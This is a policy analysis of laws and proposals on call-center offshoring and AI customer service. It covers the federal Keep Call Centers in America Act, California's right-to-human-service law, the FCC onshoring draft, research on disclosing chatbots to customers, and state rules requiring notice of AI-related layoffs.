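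Klarna and Commonwealth Bank both reversed course because the software was not ready to do all the work. Klarna's management decided that service had suffered, the same reason Delta and Santander had given for bringing their calls home. At Commonwealth Bank, the union forced a correction that management had not planned. Without the union, the bank might still have noticed the queues and hired again, but the 45 people would probably have been gone by then.

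Reversals of AI job cuts are likely to be less lasting than reshoring was. Rising costs in India eventually gave companies a financial reason to bring calls home. Software involves no wages that could rise, and it already costs far less per call than a human agent. Its quality has also improved since Klarna changed course. Some human agents may still keep their jobs because customers dislike dealing with machines, but companies have less to gain financially by accommodating that preference.

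Klarna's record fits this expectation, since its software was doing more work six months after the supposed retreat. Commonwealth Bank said it would improve how it assesses such decisions, but it did not promise to stop automating calls. The union saved 45 jobs but did not settle what would happen when the voice system improved.

### What unions have won in contracts

A union contract can set rules for AI before an employer introduces it. In December 2023, the Communications Workers of America won an early agreement of this kind from ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft. ZeniMax agreed to notify the union when AI might affect its members' work and to bargain over the effects if the union asked, though the company can still introduce the AI. These members were game testers, but call-center agents could use the same clause.

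The Culinary Union's 2023 contracts for Las Vegas hotel workers require the large casino companies to give advance notice of new technology and to pay workers who lose their jobs to it $2,000 in severance for each year of service. Severance raises the cost of replacing long-serving employees but does not stop employers from leaving jobs empty when people quit.

Some of the older clauses against offshoring may limit AI more effectively, depending on what they measure. Verizon's 2016 promise of more call-center jobs was a commitment to employ people, so it applied whether the work might otherwise go to a contractor in Manila or to software. BT's 2018 agreement required its own employees to do at least 90 percent of British service work. If that share counted only work done by people, BT could give half the calls to software, halve its staff and still comply.

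## 2025 to 2026: the right to know it is AI and to reach a person

On July 29, 2025, Senators Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, and Jim Justice, a West Virginia Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, a new version of a call-center bill that had stalled in every Congress since 2011. It kept most of the old text and added a short subsection on AI. Two weeks later Representative Kristen McDonald Rivet, a Michigan Democrat, introduced it in the House, where Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, also sponsors it. In September 2026 California enacted a law that gives callers similar rights when they deal with AI but does not address where the human agent works.

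### The federal bill's offshoring rules

The first half of the federal bill, the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), deals with companies that move work abroad. Like the 2011 bill, it would require them to give the Labor Department 120 days' notice, with the same size threshold and fines. It also keeps the 2024 version's requirement of notice when the work goes to a foreign contractor, and its public list, on which a company could stay for five years unless it brought the work back.

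The five-year ban on new federal grants and guaranteed loans also remains, but a listed company could escape it by promising to bring the work back within 180 days. The penalty on existing grants and loans is tougher than in the 2011 bill. Each month, a listed company would owe 8.3 percent of the money it had already received, so it would return nearly all the money within a year. The agency would then cancel the award.

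The Labor Department could still waive the ban to prevent substantial job losses in the United States, and large employers could often argue that the ban would cause such losses. The bill also carries over the earlier rules on federal contracts, which favor unlisted employers and keep call-center work in the country.

A company that replaced its agents with software running on American servers would face none of these penalties, because the bill defines relocation as closing or shrinking a center and transferring its operations "to another location outside of the United States." The company would owe no notice, stay off the list and keep its grants.

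The only provision on jobs lost to AI would require the Labor Department to give Congress a single report, within a year, on where the federal government's call-center work is done and how many of those jobs had disappeared because of AI. Private employers would not have to report anything about AI, though they would under Senator Banks's bill on mass-layoff notices.

### How the location rule became an AI rule

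The second half of the bill keeps the 2011 bill's rules on disclosing an agent's location and transferring callers to an American agent, with exceptions for callers who knew they were phoning a foreign business and for calls about emergency services.

The new subsection applies the same procedure to AI. A business using AI for customer service would have to disclose it at the start of the call. It would also have to tell callers that they could ask for a human in the United States, if possible by saying a word such as "agent." The same transfer clause covers both rules, so the drafters only had to add a second situation in which callers could use a right that CWA had sought since 2008.

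The borrowed wording fits AI less well because the bill defines AI as any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations or decisions. An agent in Ohio who reads suggested replies from a screen is arguably using AI to serve the customer, so the company might have to disclose AI to a caller who is talking to a person. The FTC would have a year to write detailed rules, which could settle the question.

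As in 2011, the disclosure rules have no minimum company size. A two-person plumbing firm that uses AI to answer the phone at midnight would have to transfer callers "immediately" to an American, though it may have nobody available at that hour. The FTC could exempt types of business, but only in "exceptionally compelling circumstances."

The wtfvote.us tracking page *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* shows no action on the Senate version of the bill since it was referred to the Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. The House version has been in four committees since August 2025, according to wtfvote.us. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027. CWA was still promoting the bill in October 2026, when an official from its Midwestern district discussed it on America's Work Force Union Podcast's *CWA on Call Centers and Ohio AFL-CIO on Election Prep*. The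 episode summary describes the bill only as a measure against offshoring.

### California's right to human customer service

Rick Chavez Zbur, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, introduced AB 1609, the Right to Human Customer Service Act, in January 2026. The bill's first version would have required large companies to connect a customer with a live representative within five minutes of a request, by chat or phone (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026).

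CWA's California district sponsored the bill, which in that state means it proposed the bill and organized support for it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) lists ten supporting organizations. Nine represent workers, including the Teamsters and the hotel workers' union UNITE HERE, and the tenth is the advocacy group TechEquity Action. The list includes no general consumer organization, although nearly all the arguments for the bill concerned consumers.

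The same analysis lists 22 opponents, including associations of banks, insurers, debt collectors, travel companies and technology firms. The California Chamber of Commerce led the coalition and argued in a June letter (CalChamber, 2026) that strict time limits would rush agents, cause mistakes and weaken fraud checks. It also said companies might have to staff for their busiest periods at all times. In *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), the libertarian Reason Foundation called the limits too rigid and said gaps in enforcement would undermine the bill's purpose.

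InternetWorks, a trade group for online companies, argued that offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger expensive duties toward all users, and that companies might drop useful AI and offer static help pages instead. The objection was reasonable for early versions of the bill, which covered only companies that made a chatbot available to Californians. The final law covers every large company that sells to consumers in the state, whether or not it uses AI, so a company that removed its chatbot would still have to provide a person.

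Zbur accepted many of the coalition's requests. The table compares early provisions with the enacted text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026). The early provisions come from Zbur's announcement, an April CalChamber letter, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026).

| Subject | Early versions, January to April 2026 | Enacted law |
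|---|---|---|
| Reaching a person | Within 5 minutes | Good-faith effort to connect within 15 minutes, or to give an appointment within one business day |
| Time on hold | Under 5 minutes at once, 10 in total | Good-faith effort to stay within 15 minutes at once, one hour in total |
| Phone service | Apparently required, even of online platforms | Not required of companies that had none on January 1, 2027 |
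| Customer's choices | Estimated wait; choice of text, email or phone | Neither |
| Detailed rules | Attorney general could write them | No such power |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 | $5,000 for the first violation, $10,000 for each later one |

The most important words are "good faith", a standard that a company meets if it uses "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to achieve compliance. The Assembly committee wrote in April that the amendment had significantly reduced the burden on business. The coalition still opposed the bill in June and failed to win other changes that would have excluded people who were not yet customers, required a warning before any fine, and let companies insist that customers try the chatbot first.

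The Assembly approved the bill by 56 votes to 16 and later accepted the Senate's changes by 58 to 18. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 28, 2026, with five other measures on everyday annoyances, including loud streaming advertisements and library cards for teenagers. "A little common sense goes a long way," he said, according to *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026). He presented the law as a convenience for customers. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026).

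### One caller under both laws

Suppose a Californian phones her bank and voice software answers. California's law covers the bank if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million nationwide. The bank may not present the software as human, and it must disclose that the software is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. The law does not require proof of intent, unlike a 2018 California law that banned hiding that a bot was artificial, with intent to deceive, in order to sell something or influence a vote.

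If she says "agent," the bank must make a good-faith effort to connect her by 2:15 or give her an appointment by Wednesday afternoon. The person she reaches can be in Manila, because the law defines a customer service agent as "a natural person" who serves customers as the company's employee, contractor or representative, wherever that person is. The agent does not have to disclose their location, and the law gives her no right to speak to an American instead.

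Under the federal bill, the software would have to identify itself as AI even if nobody could mistake it for a person, and it would have to offer the caller a human agent in the United States. The table compares the two measures in other situations.

| Situation | California law | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|
| She asks for a person | 15 minutes or an appointment; any country | Immediate transfer within the US |
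| An agent in Manila answers | No location disclosure | Agent states location and offers a transfer |
| She calls at midnight, when customer service is closed | AI disclosure only | Same rules as in the daytime |
| She calls a small local company | Not covered | Covered |
| The company breaks the rules | Public prosecutors can seek penalties | FTC can act |

Callers can't sue under the California law. The size of the penalties depends on what counts as one violation, which the law does not define. If every late connection counts, 1,000 of them could cost a company nearly $10 million. If a court treated a month of long queues as a single first violation, the maximum would be $5,000. CalChamber asked legislators to rule out penalties for each call, but the final text does not.

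The law exempts hospitals, credit-reporting agencies and water services that comply with state rules. It also exempts phone services that comply with the state's service-quality rules. Many of CWA's customer service members work for phone companies such as AT&T and Verizon, so the law may protect fewer of the union's members than its sponsorship suggests.

### What happens when customers are told

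A disclosure rule can affect jobs if customers react strongly enough that companies change whether a person or a machine answers. The best-known evidence on AI is a field experiment reported in *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues, 2019). A financial company in Asia made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers, randomly assigned to a human or a chatbot. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient human workers and about four times as much as inexperienced ones. When the chatbot identified itself at the start, purchases fell by almost 80 percent. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it performed just as well.

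A company that lost that many sales by disclosing its AI would have good reason to keep human salespeople. But the experiment involved structured sales calls, in which the customer can hang up. Someone disputing a bank charge needs an answer and will often put up with a machine to get it. Voice software has also improved greatly since 2019, and the effect was weaker among customers who had used AI before, as far more people now have.

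The effect was also weaker when the chatbot identified itself later in the conversation. The federal bill would require disclosure at the beginning, so a company could not delay it. California's law requires a "clear and conspicuous" disclosure but sets no time for it. A company might wait to disclose until the conversation was well under way, though a prosecutor could argue that this was too late to be clear.

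Research on customer service has produced more mixed results. In *Trust Me, I'm a Bot* (2022), Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt asked people to imagine dealing with a company's chatbot. When the service was important to them, disclosing that it was a chatbot reduced their trust, which made them less willing to stay with the company. But when the chatbot failed to solve the problem, people who knew it was a machine were more willing to stay, perhaps because they expected less of it.

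*Blame the Bot* (Crolic, Thomaz, Hadi and colleagues, 2022) combined records from a telecom company with experiments and found that angry customers were less satisfied when a chatbot seemed more human, because it raised expectations that it did not meet. A company that handles many complaints may therefore lose little, or even gain, by obeying California's ban on posing as human. Disclosure seems to hurt companies most in sales, while most of the jobs at issue are in service.

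There is less experimental evidence on location disclosure. In *How Call Center Location Impacts Expectations of Service from Reputable Versus Lesser Known Firms* (2007), Roggeveen, Bharadwaj and Hoyer found that an offshore location mainly lowered people's expectations of companies they did not know well. If that holds on real calls, location disclosure would put the least pressure on well-known companies such as large banks and airlines, which employ or hire many of the agents. But the study measured expectations, and a bad call can change a customer's mind. Delta moved its calls back to the United States after customers complained about their experience with its foreign centers.

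No known experiment has compared the two disclosures on the same callers to see whether they ask for a person after hearing "I am an AI system" more often than they ask for an American after hearing "I am in Manila."

### What customers say they want

The Assembly committee cited an Ipsos paper in which 88 percent of respondents preferred to talk to a person and only 35 percent thought chatbots solved their problems effectively. The Senate committee wrote at the start of its analysis that chatbots were increasingly common and "everybody hates them."

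The surveys also show that most people would wait only a few minutes to avoid an AI assistant. The Senate committee quoted a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 percent would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Of those, 12 percent would wait more than five minutes, and another 16 percent would wait 11 minutes or longer. Nearly three-quarters of the people who preferred a human would therefore give up within five minutes. Zbur's original limit was close to the time they would wait. Under the enacted law, a bank could comply by connecting callers after 14 minutes, when most of them might already have hung up or gone back to the software.

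Some resistance to AI depends on how well it works. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,001 American adults, which found that more than half had tried to get around a chatbot. Only 13.6 percent trusted AI with complex requests, but 85 percent said they would be very or somewhat likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Parloa, which paid for the survey, sells AI customer service and benefits from the 85 percent figure. That figure is still consistent with the other findings, since many of the complaints are about chatbots that misunderstand people or trap them in loops.

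### Customers or jobs

CWA has said the measure would benefit both customers and workers. Its April letter to the Assembly committee was mostly about frustrated customers, but it also said that AI "risks displacing workers" without proper protections. After Newsom signed the bill, CWA announced that the law would "help protect the jobs of CWA customer service representatives" and listed it with other California measures on AI at work, including one on automated dismissals.

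The law can protect jobs only if enough callers ask for a person. In the earlier example, software completes 4,000 three-minute calls a day, which once took 200 hours of agents' time, or about 29 agents with seven hours of calls each. If one caller in ten asks for a person, the center needs about three of those agents back. If half of them ask, it needs about 14. The law does not stop the company from cutting the other 15 jobs or require it to notify anyone of the cuts.

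A strict time limit would have done more for employment, because a company that must answer within five minutes needs spare agents for busy hours. The appointment option removes most of that need, since a bank can move Monday morning's requests to a quieter time that afternoon or on Tuesday and manage with fewer people. The amendments that made the bill acceptable to legislators therefore removed much of its value to workers, and customers lost some speed as well.

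The jobs that remain may not stay in the United States. A large company that automates its simple calls needs a smaller group of people to take transfers, and California's law gives it no reason to keep them in the state. At the wage differences of the past two decades, many companies would probably choose Manila. The federal bill would discourage that by letting each caller insist on an American agent. The Federal Communications Commission has also proposed location disclosure. California legislators had a reason to avoid the subject, because a rule that treated agents abroad worse than those in Fresno would have invited the constitutional objections that helped defeat earlier state bills. A rule that distinguishes only between people and software largely avoids those objections.

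Customers can gain from the law even if it saves no jobs. Someone with a blocked bank card or a wrong bill gets a defined way to reach a person, and a company that makes that impossible risks a penalty. That protection will still matter when software solves nine calls out of ten, because the tenth caller will need a person. The benefit to agents shrinks as the software improves, since fewer callers will ask for them.

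## 2026: the FCC plan to bring call centers back

While the Keep Call Centers in America Act waited in committee, the Federal Communications Commission proposed similar rules. On March 26, 2026, it voted unanimously to seek comment on limiting how phone, cable and internet companies use foreign call centers. In 2011, an FCC chairman had only publicized a voluntary jobs pledge. Chairman Brendan Carr, a Republican, wrote in *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (2026) that it was "time for this offshoring to end." Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, supported seeking comment and wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* (2026) that she wanted to hear from the companies that would have to follow the plan's "extensive new regulations."

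The commission must consider public comments and vote again before any draft rule can take effect. In *FCC Advances Contact Center Onshoring Initiative*, Smart Customer Service expected adoption later in the year. Companies, unions and trade groups filed comments on June 2 and replies on June 29, but no final vote had been reported by early December 2026.

### What the draft would require

The rules would cover landline and mobile phone companies, internet phone services that connect to the ordinary phone network, and cable and satellite television companies, as well as internet service from those companies and their affiliates. The draft does not cover banks, airlines or shops, though the FCC asked whether it could extend the rules to other businesses through its control of American phone numbers.

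| Subject | Draft rule | What the FCC left open |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | Agents abroad may handle no more than "[XX] percent" of calls | The number; it asked about 30 percent |
| Location | Customers learn at the start that the agent is outside the US | Whether to name the country |
| Transfer | On request, to an agent in the US, with no longer a wait than on calls sent there directly | How quickly the transfer must happen |
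| Sensitive transactions | Agents in the US handle anything involving passwords, Social Security numbers, or bank or card details | Which other transactions to add |
| Language | Agents abroad must be proficient in "American Standard English" | Which test, and whether every agent must pass it |
| Foreign adversaries | No agents in countries on a federal list that includes China | Whether to bar those countries' citizens elsewhere |

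Internet companies would also have to print the share of calls handled in the United States on the label that shows customers their prices and speeds.

The proposal uses the 30 percent figure in two ways. The FCC asked about limiting agents abroad to 30 percent of calls, but it also asked what companies would do if American agents had to answer at least 30, 50 or 75 percent. A company that sends 60 percent of its calls abroad would already meet a 30 percent American minimum, while a 30 percent limit on calls handled abroad would require it to bring half of those calls home.

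The draft would also exempt a company that replaced all its foreign agents with software running in the United States, because its disclosure and transfer requirements apply only to companies that "utilize" agents abroad. The FCC wrote that it was not seeking comment on regulating AI specifically.

CWA said the plan contained elements modeled on the union's own policy, but one of its main complaints was that the plan ignored the threat from AI agents. It said customers needed a right to a human representative. It also objected that the rules would not cover large employers such as American Airlines and Amazon.

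### Is foreign service worse?

The FCC argued that service had suffered because companies moved calls abroad. It cited low satisfaction scores, customer complaints and a 2015 settlement with AT&T, whose call-center staff in three foreign countries had sold information that people used to unlock stolen phones. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) replied that the surveys measured call centers in general, that only dissatisfied customers file complaints, and that the AT&T case was over a decade old. These criticisms are fair. The settlement shows that abuse happened, but not that agents abroad steal data more often than agents at home.

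The industry's evidence is no better. National Law Review's *These Call Centers Are Secure* (2026) quotes filings in which one unnamed phone company said its offshore agents resolved problems 12 percent more often than its American ones. The satellite company EchoStar said its foreign and domestic centers scored about the same, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Telecom Industry Opposes FCC Proposal to Onshore Call Centers* (2026). These companies have a financial interest in the comparison, and they choose which calls go abroad. Rick Ruth, a regulatory specialist at the call-software company CTM, told Smart Customer Service that offshore centers tend to handle standardized calls while American agents often do better on complex ones. If so, the offshore agents may score well because they get easier calls. Companies could test this by randomly assigning similar calls to the two groups.

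### Accents and "American Standard English"

Companies have tried to change how foreign agents sound since the early years of offshoring. In the 2000s, Indian contractors hired dialect coaches to teach "accent neutralization," which meant dropping regional pronunciations. Many agents also used American names on calls. Customers kept complaining, and the FCC quoted one who said every call with AT&T had involved a "horrible language barrier."

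The FCC defined American Standard English as the formal English of business and academia, as taught in schools and tested on the SAT college entrance exam. Linguists generally use "standard English" to mean grammar and vocabulary, which people can use correctly in any accent. But the FCC also complained of "regional pronunciations" and asked whether a test should cover tone, idioms and American culture. It named three existing tests, including the TOEIC, which employers use to assess workplace English. An agent in Manila might pass any of them and still have an accent that some callers find difficult, so the number of agents who qualified would depend on the choice of test.

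The language rule would apply only to agents outside the United States, so companies could hire domestic agents without testing their English. It would also cover agents abroad who serve Spanish-speaking Americans, because the FCC assumed that these agents need English to read scripts and account records. Claro, which sells phone and internet service in Puerto Rico, objected that most people there speak Spanish.

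CWA called the language requirement a "xenophobic strawman" in its comments, according to Broadband Breakfast. It blamed poor service on working conditions, citing a 2017 study that found AT&T's agents in the Philippines earned $1.60 to $2.05 an hour. The union has tried for two decades to keep calls in the United States without blaming the people who answer them abroad, and it passed up a chance to support a federal limit that did blame them. CTIA, the trade group for AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, said its members already enforced English standards, according to PhoneArena's *AT&T, T-Mobile, and Verizon coalition explains why users wouldn't benefit*.

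Software can now do some of what the dialect coaches did. Sanas, an American company, sells a program that changes an agent's accent during a live call. Its chief executive, Sharath Narayana, told Smart Customer Service that clear communication matters more than geography and that the answer was to remove "the communication gaps that create confusion." His product is one way to do that, and companies buy it mainly because they use foreign agents.

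If accent-altering software works well, it weakens the case for a language rule that covers pronunciation. It also strengthens the case for location disclosure, since callers could no longer guess from an agent's voice that the call had gone abroad. The FCC's draft has no rule on altered voices, although an overseas agent using the software would still have to disclose being outside the country. California's new customer service law would not require disclosure of the software, because the agent is a real person. The Keep Call Centers in America Act might require it, because the bill defines AI so broadly.

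In 2024 the FCC ruled that an older law's limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI that resembles a human voice. A company that used accent-altering software on sales calls might have to show that this ruling did not apply to a live agent with a modified voice.

### When a cap creates jobs and when it speeds up automation

Opponents mainly argued that the plan would destroy the jobs it was meant to bring back. The National Retail Federation said it could leave fewer American contact-center jobs by "hastening transitions that reduce human roles over time," according to Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Narayana said the cost would push companies toward automation. Retailers benefit from cheap foreign agents, and Sanas sells software to companies that employ such agents, so both had reason to predict a bad outcome. The industry's witness at the 2008 House hearing had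 made the same prediction about location disclosure.

The FCC's published pay figures provide a test of the argument. The table assumes that an agent takes six calls an hour for 2,080 hours a year, or 12,480 calls.

| Agent's country | Average yearly pay | Pay per call |
|---|---|---|
| India | $2,904 | $0.23 |
| Philippines | $5,115 | $0.41 |
| Mexico | $16,252 | $1.30 |
| United States | $46,372 | $3.72 |

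The American figure comes from government data. The FCC also cited an estimate of $66,809 from the job site Indeed, which would raise American pay to $5.35 a call. None of these figures include buildings, supervision or a contractor's profit. Those costs raise the price of a call in Manila by a larger percentage, so the real relative gap is narrower.

Suppose software costs $1 for each call it completes. Without a cap, a company would keep using agents in Manila at 41 cents. With a cap, calls above the limit have to go to an American agent at $3.72 or to the software, which is cheaper. In this case the opponents are right, because the cap causes the automation. A cap has this effect whenever software costs more than a foreign agent but less than an American one.

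The cap would also make mediocre software worth buying. If the company pays $1 for every attempt and sends the failures to an American agent, the software saves money once it completes 27 percent of calls, even though the other 73 percent of callers would have to explain their problem twice.

If software costs only pennies a call, the company will automate every call the software can complete, with or without a cap on offshore calls. The cap then affects only the harder calls that still need a person, which it moves to the United States. As AI gets cheaper, it therefore becomes less plausible to blame a cap for automation, but the cap also has fewer calls to bring back.

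How the FCC counts calls could matter as much as what they cost. Suppose a company gets 1,000 calls a day, and agents in the United States answer 300 while agents in Manila answer 700. To meet a 30 percent cap on calls answered abroad, it could move 400 calls from Manila to the United States, or it could have software answer those 400 instead. If automated calls count toward the total, Manila's share would fall to 30 percent either way, and the company could comply without hiring any Americans.

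If the cap counted only calls that people answer, Manila's share in the second case would be half. The company would then have to move another 120 calls to the United States or automate about 170 more. The FCC asked how to define the calls subject to the cap, so it could still close this loophole.

The rule on sensitive transactions might protect more American jobs than the cap. It would require a "customer representative" in the United States to handle a password reset or a card payment, but the draft does not define that term. If the FCC decided that it meant a person, a company with any agents abroad could not leave those tasks to software.

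The industry's own cost estimate also suggests that many jobs are at stake. CTIA estimated that handling 70 percent of calls in America would cost wireless companies more than $6.3 billion over three years and $1.8 billion a year after that (Crenshaw, 2026, *Reply Comments on Onshoring FCC*). If the $1.8 billion were entirely the pay gap between American and Philippine agents, it would correspond to about 44,000 American jobs. The true number would be lower because the estimate must include other expenses. Still, much of what the companies described as a burden would be wages for American workers, unless the companies automated the calls instead.

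The best independent evidence comes from farming. In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (2018), the economists Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel studied the end of the bracero program, which had brought Mexican workers to American farms until 1964. Congress expected farmers to hire Americans at higher pay, but wages rose no faster in the states that lost the most Mexican workers than in states that had never used them. Farmers bought harvesting machines for crops that had them, such as tomatoes, and often grew less of the crops that didn't. Phone companies can't stop answering calls as easily as farmers can stop growing a crop, so they would probably hire some Americans for the calls that software cannot handle.

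### Does the FCC have the power?

The FCC can adopt only rules that Congress has authorized, and it listed more than a dozen legal provisions that might support its plan. The most important is section 201(b) of the Communications Act, which requires a phone company's practices "in connection with" its service to be just and reasonable. The FCC asked whether this requirement covers how a company deals with customers about bills and outages.

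INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance (2026), two telecom trade groups, replied that the FCC had misdescribed the practice. They argued that the agency was proposing to regulate where companies put their staff, and that this choice is not part of providing phone service. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce read the law even more narrowly, as covering only practices that resemble setting prices. Recent Supreme Court decisions help both arguments. Since 2024, courts have not had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, and under the "major questions" doctrine an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance.

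The FCC may base its call-center plan on a reading of the law that Carr has opposed. In 2023 he dissented when the commission extended its data breach rules to cover customers' personally identifiable information (PII), such as Social Security numbers, writing that Congress "never gave us authority to regulate PII in this manner." In 2025 a federal appeals court agreed with him about one provision but upheld the rules under section 201(b). The FCC then asked the court to pause the case while it reconsidered the rules. Six months later, under Carr's leadership, it cited the same ruling as possible support for the call-center plan. INCOMPAS and the Cloud Communications Alliance called this "ironic, to say the least." The FCC had only asked whether the ruling applied, but if it adopted the plan on that basis, Carr would be relying on a much broader reading of the law than the one he had defended.

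The FCC has stronger legal authority over cable companies. Another section of the act requires it to set customer service standards for them, including for service calls, and it already requires them to answer the phone within 30 seconds under normal conditions. The Chamber disputes that this authority extends to where agents are located. A rule limited to cable would have a better chance in court, but it would change little at Charter, one of the largest cable companies. According to Broadband Breakfast, Charter has already moved its own calls to the United States and has promised to do the same at Cox, a cable company it was buying. Charter asked the FCC to exempt companies whose customer service is entirely American. Carr praised the Cox promise, which came with a type of merger that the FCC reviews.

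Another objection is that the FCC has no power over foreign employees. The National Creditors Bar Association raised it against the language rule, according to *FCC Told It Can't Make Foreign Call Centers Speak English* (Dreid, 2026). This objection is weaker than the one about section 201(b), because the draft places its duties on the American company, and the Communications Act treats the acts of a phone company's contractors as the company's own. In 1999 an appeals court upheld FCC limits on what American carriers could pay foreign carriers, even though the limits affected companies abroad.

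Few of the plan's supporters defended its legal basis. Crenshaw, who works for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, wrote that no commenter had offered a serious defense of the FCC's authority. He said America First Legal, a conservative group that argued from national security, came closest. Even CWA told the FCC that the agency had limited power over these practices.

### The First Amendment question

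The location rule also raises a free-speech issue because it would require companies to disclose information. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel*, the government may require a business to give customers factual, uncontroversial information about its services if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Many other limits on commercial speech must pass a stricter test from the 1980 *Central Hudson* decision. The FCC cited both tests and noted that it had defended earlier billing rules under them. CTIA and the cable industry's trade group argued that the new rules would violate the First Amendment.

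The location rule should be the easiest part to defend. In 2014 a federal appeals court upheld labels showing the country where meat animals were born, raised and slaughtered. An agent's country is a similar fact, and in 2008 CWA compared disclosing it to labeling shirts. The FCC's sample disclosure goes further because the agent would also offer a transfer on every call. Opponents could argue that this makes companies advertise against their own staff. The language rule is more vulnerable to challenge because it regulates how agents speak and applies only to those abroad.

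### A tax on outsourcing, and the trading partners

Congress could avoid most of these disputes by using its power to tax. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, introduced the Halting International Relocation of Employment (HIRE) Act in September 2025. The bill would tax American companies 25 percent on payments to foreign providers for work that benefits American consumers, and companies could no longer deduct those payments from their taxable income. The revenue would pay for apprenticeships and training.

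The tax would be far heavier than the 25 cents a call that Schumer proposed in 2010, but it would still leave a large pay gap. If a Manila contractor charges $12,000 a year for each agent, the client's cost is $9,480 after the deduction at the 21 percent corporate tax rate. Under the HIRE Act, it would be $15,000. An American agent earning the average pay reported by the government would cost about $36,600 after the deduction, before benefits. Fees to an American software company would escape the tax and remain deductible, so the bill, like a cap, would make AI more attractive.

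Either measure could draw objections from the countries that do the work. India raised the American state bills at the World Trade Organization in 2004, and a national limit would affect far more of its trade than New Jersey's help line did. The FCC anticipated a challenge, noting that the main treaty on trade in services lets countries protect personal data and act against fraud. That exception fits the rule on passwords and card numbers fairly well, but it would be harder to use for a cap on ordinary billing calls, which Carr has described as a way to bring jobs home. The Philippines has even more reason to object, since its call centers depend on American clients. If a cap sped up automation, Filipino agents could lose work that no American agent would gain.

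## 2025 to 2026: the coalition for limits on AI layoffs

The call-center measures apply to one kind of work, but AI is replacing people in many others. In November 2026 consumer-goods makers and insurers joined technology companies in citing AI as a reason for job cuts, as Giella reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (2026). Unions and legislators have responded mainly by trying to make employers report such layoffs.

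Their laws resemble the relocation notice requirements that several states adopted for call centers, but they depend on a fact that is harder to establish. A company knows whether it has moved calls to Manila, while it must often use its own judgment to decide whether software caused a layoff.

### New York's checkbox

The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people at one site. New York's version requires 90 days' notice. It covers employers with as few as 50 employees and layoffs of as few as 25 people, according to SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs*.

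In March 2025 New York became the first state to ask about AI on its layoff notice form, according to Bloomberg Tax's *New York State Seeks Data on Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). Employers mark a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs and name the technology. More than 160 companies filed notices over the next year or so, and none blamed AI or automation, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

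Other sources give very different answers. The table's first row comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that counts announced job cuts, as cited by Giella. The second and fourth come from National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026).

| Who gave the reason | Period | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| US employers announcing job cuts | January to November 2026 | Cited for 142,393 cuts, 21% of the total |
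| Employers whose layoffs the company SkillSyncer tracks | To July 1, 2026 | A contributing cause in 56% of 267 layoffs |
| Companies filing New York notices | First year of the checkbox | None |
| Laid-off workers, in a Gallup poll | Published June 2026 | The main reason, according to 1% |

These sources count different things, so their percentages are unlikely to match. But employers nationwide cited AI for more than 54,000 job cuts in 2025, so it would be surprising if no New York employer had a similar layoff to report.

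Part of the explanation may be that New York never changed the law itself, so employers may think the question is optional. The form also does not explain how large a contribution counts. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" until the state gives clear guidance.

In a survey of 1,000 hiring managers, 59 percent admitted to emphasizing AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders," according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026). Investors may reward a company for replacing people with AI, but a state labor department won't. Companies' public announcements may therefore overstate AI's role in layoffs, while the New York forms probably understate it.

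New Jersey's list of relocated call centers is also empty, but that could mean few companies moved enough work to trigger the law. New York's empty boxes are more informative because the companies that left them blank were laying people off at the time.

Trade Adjustment Assistance handled the question of what caused a layoff better than New York's form does. Workers had a reason to gather evidence, and government investigators decided their claims. Nobody gains directly from a correct answer on the New York form, and workers have no procedure for contesting a wrong one.

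### What California kept and dropped

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 951 on September 30, 2026. The law applies when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure "in whole or in substantial part." From July 2027, the employer must add details to the notice it must already give, including which of the workers' job functions the technology will take over. The state will publish summaries and must report to legislators by 2028 on how AI is affecting hiring.

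The bill was originally much stronger. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), an early version would have required 90 days' notice before AI displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. At employers with more than 100 workers, displaced workers would have had first chance at other openings. Employers would also have had to tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI.

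None of those provisions survived. The enacted law leaves the existing thresholds, 60-day notice period and penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). Although other amendments weakened the bill, an Assembly committee broadened the June version, which covered only layoffs caused entirely by automation, by adding the words "or in substantial part."

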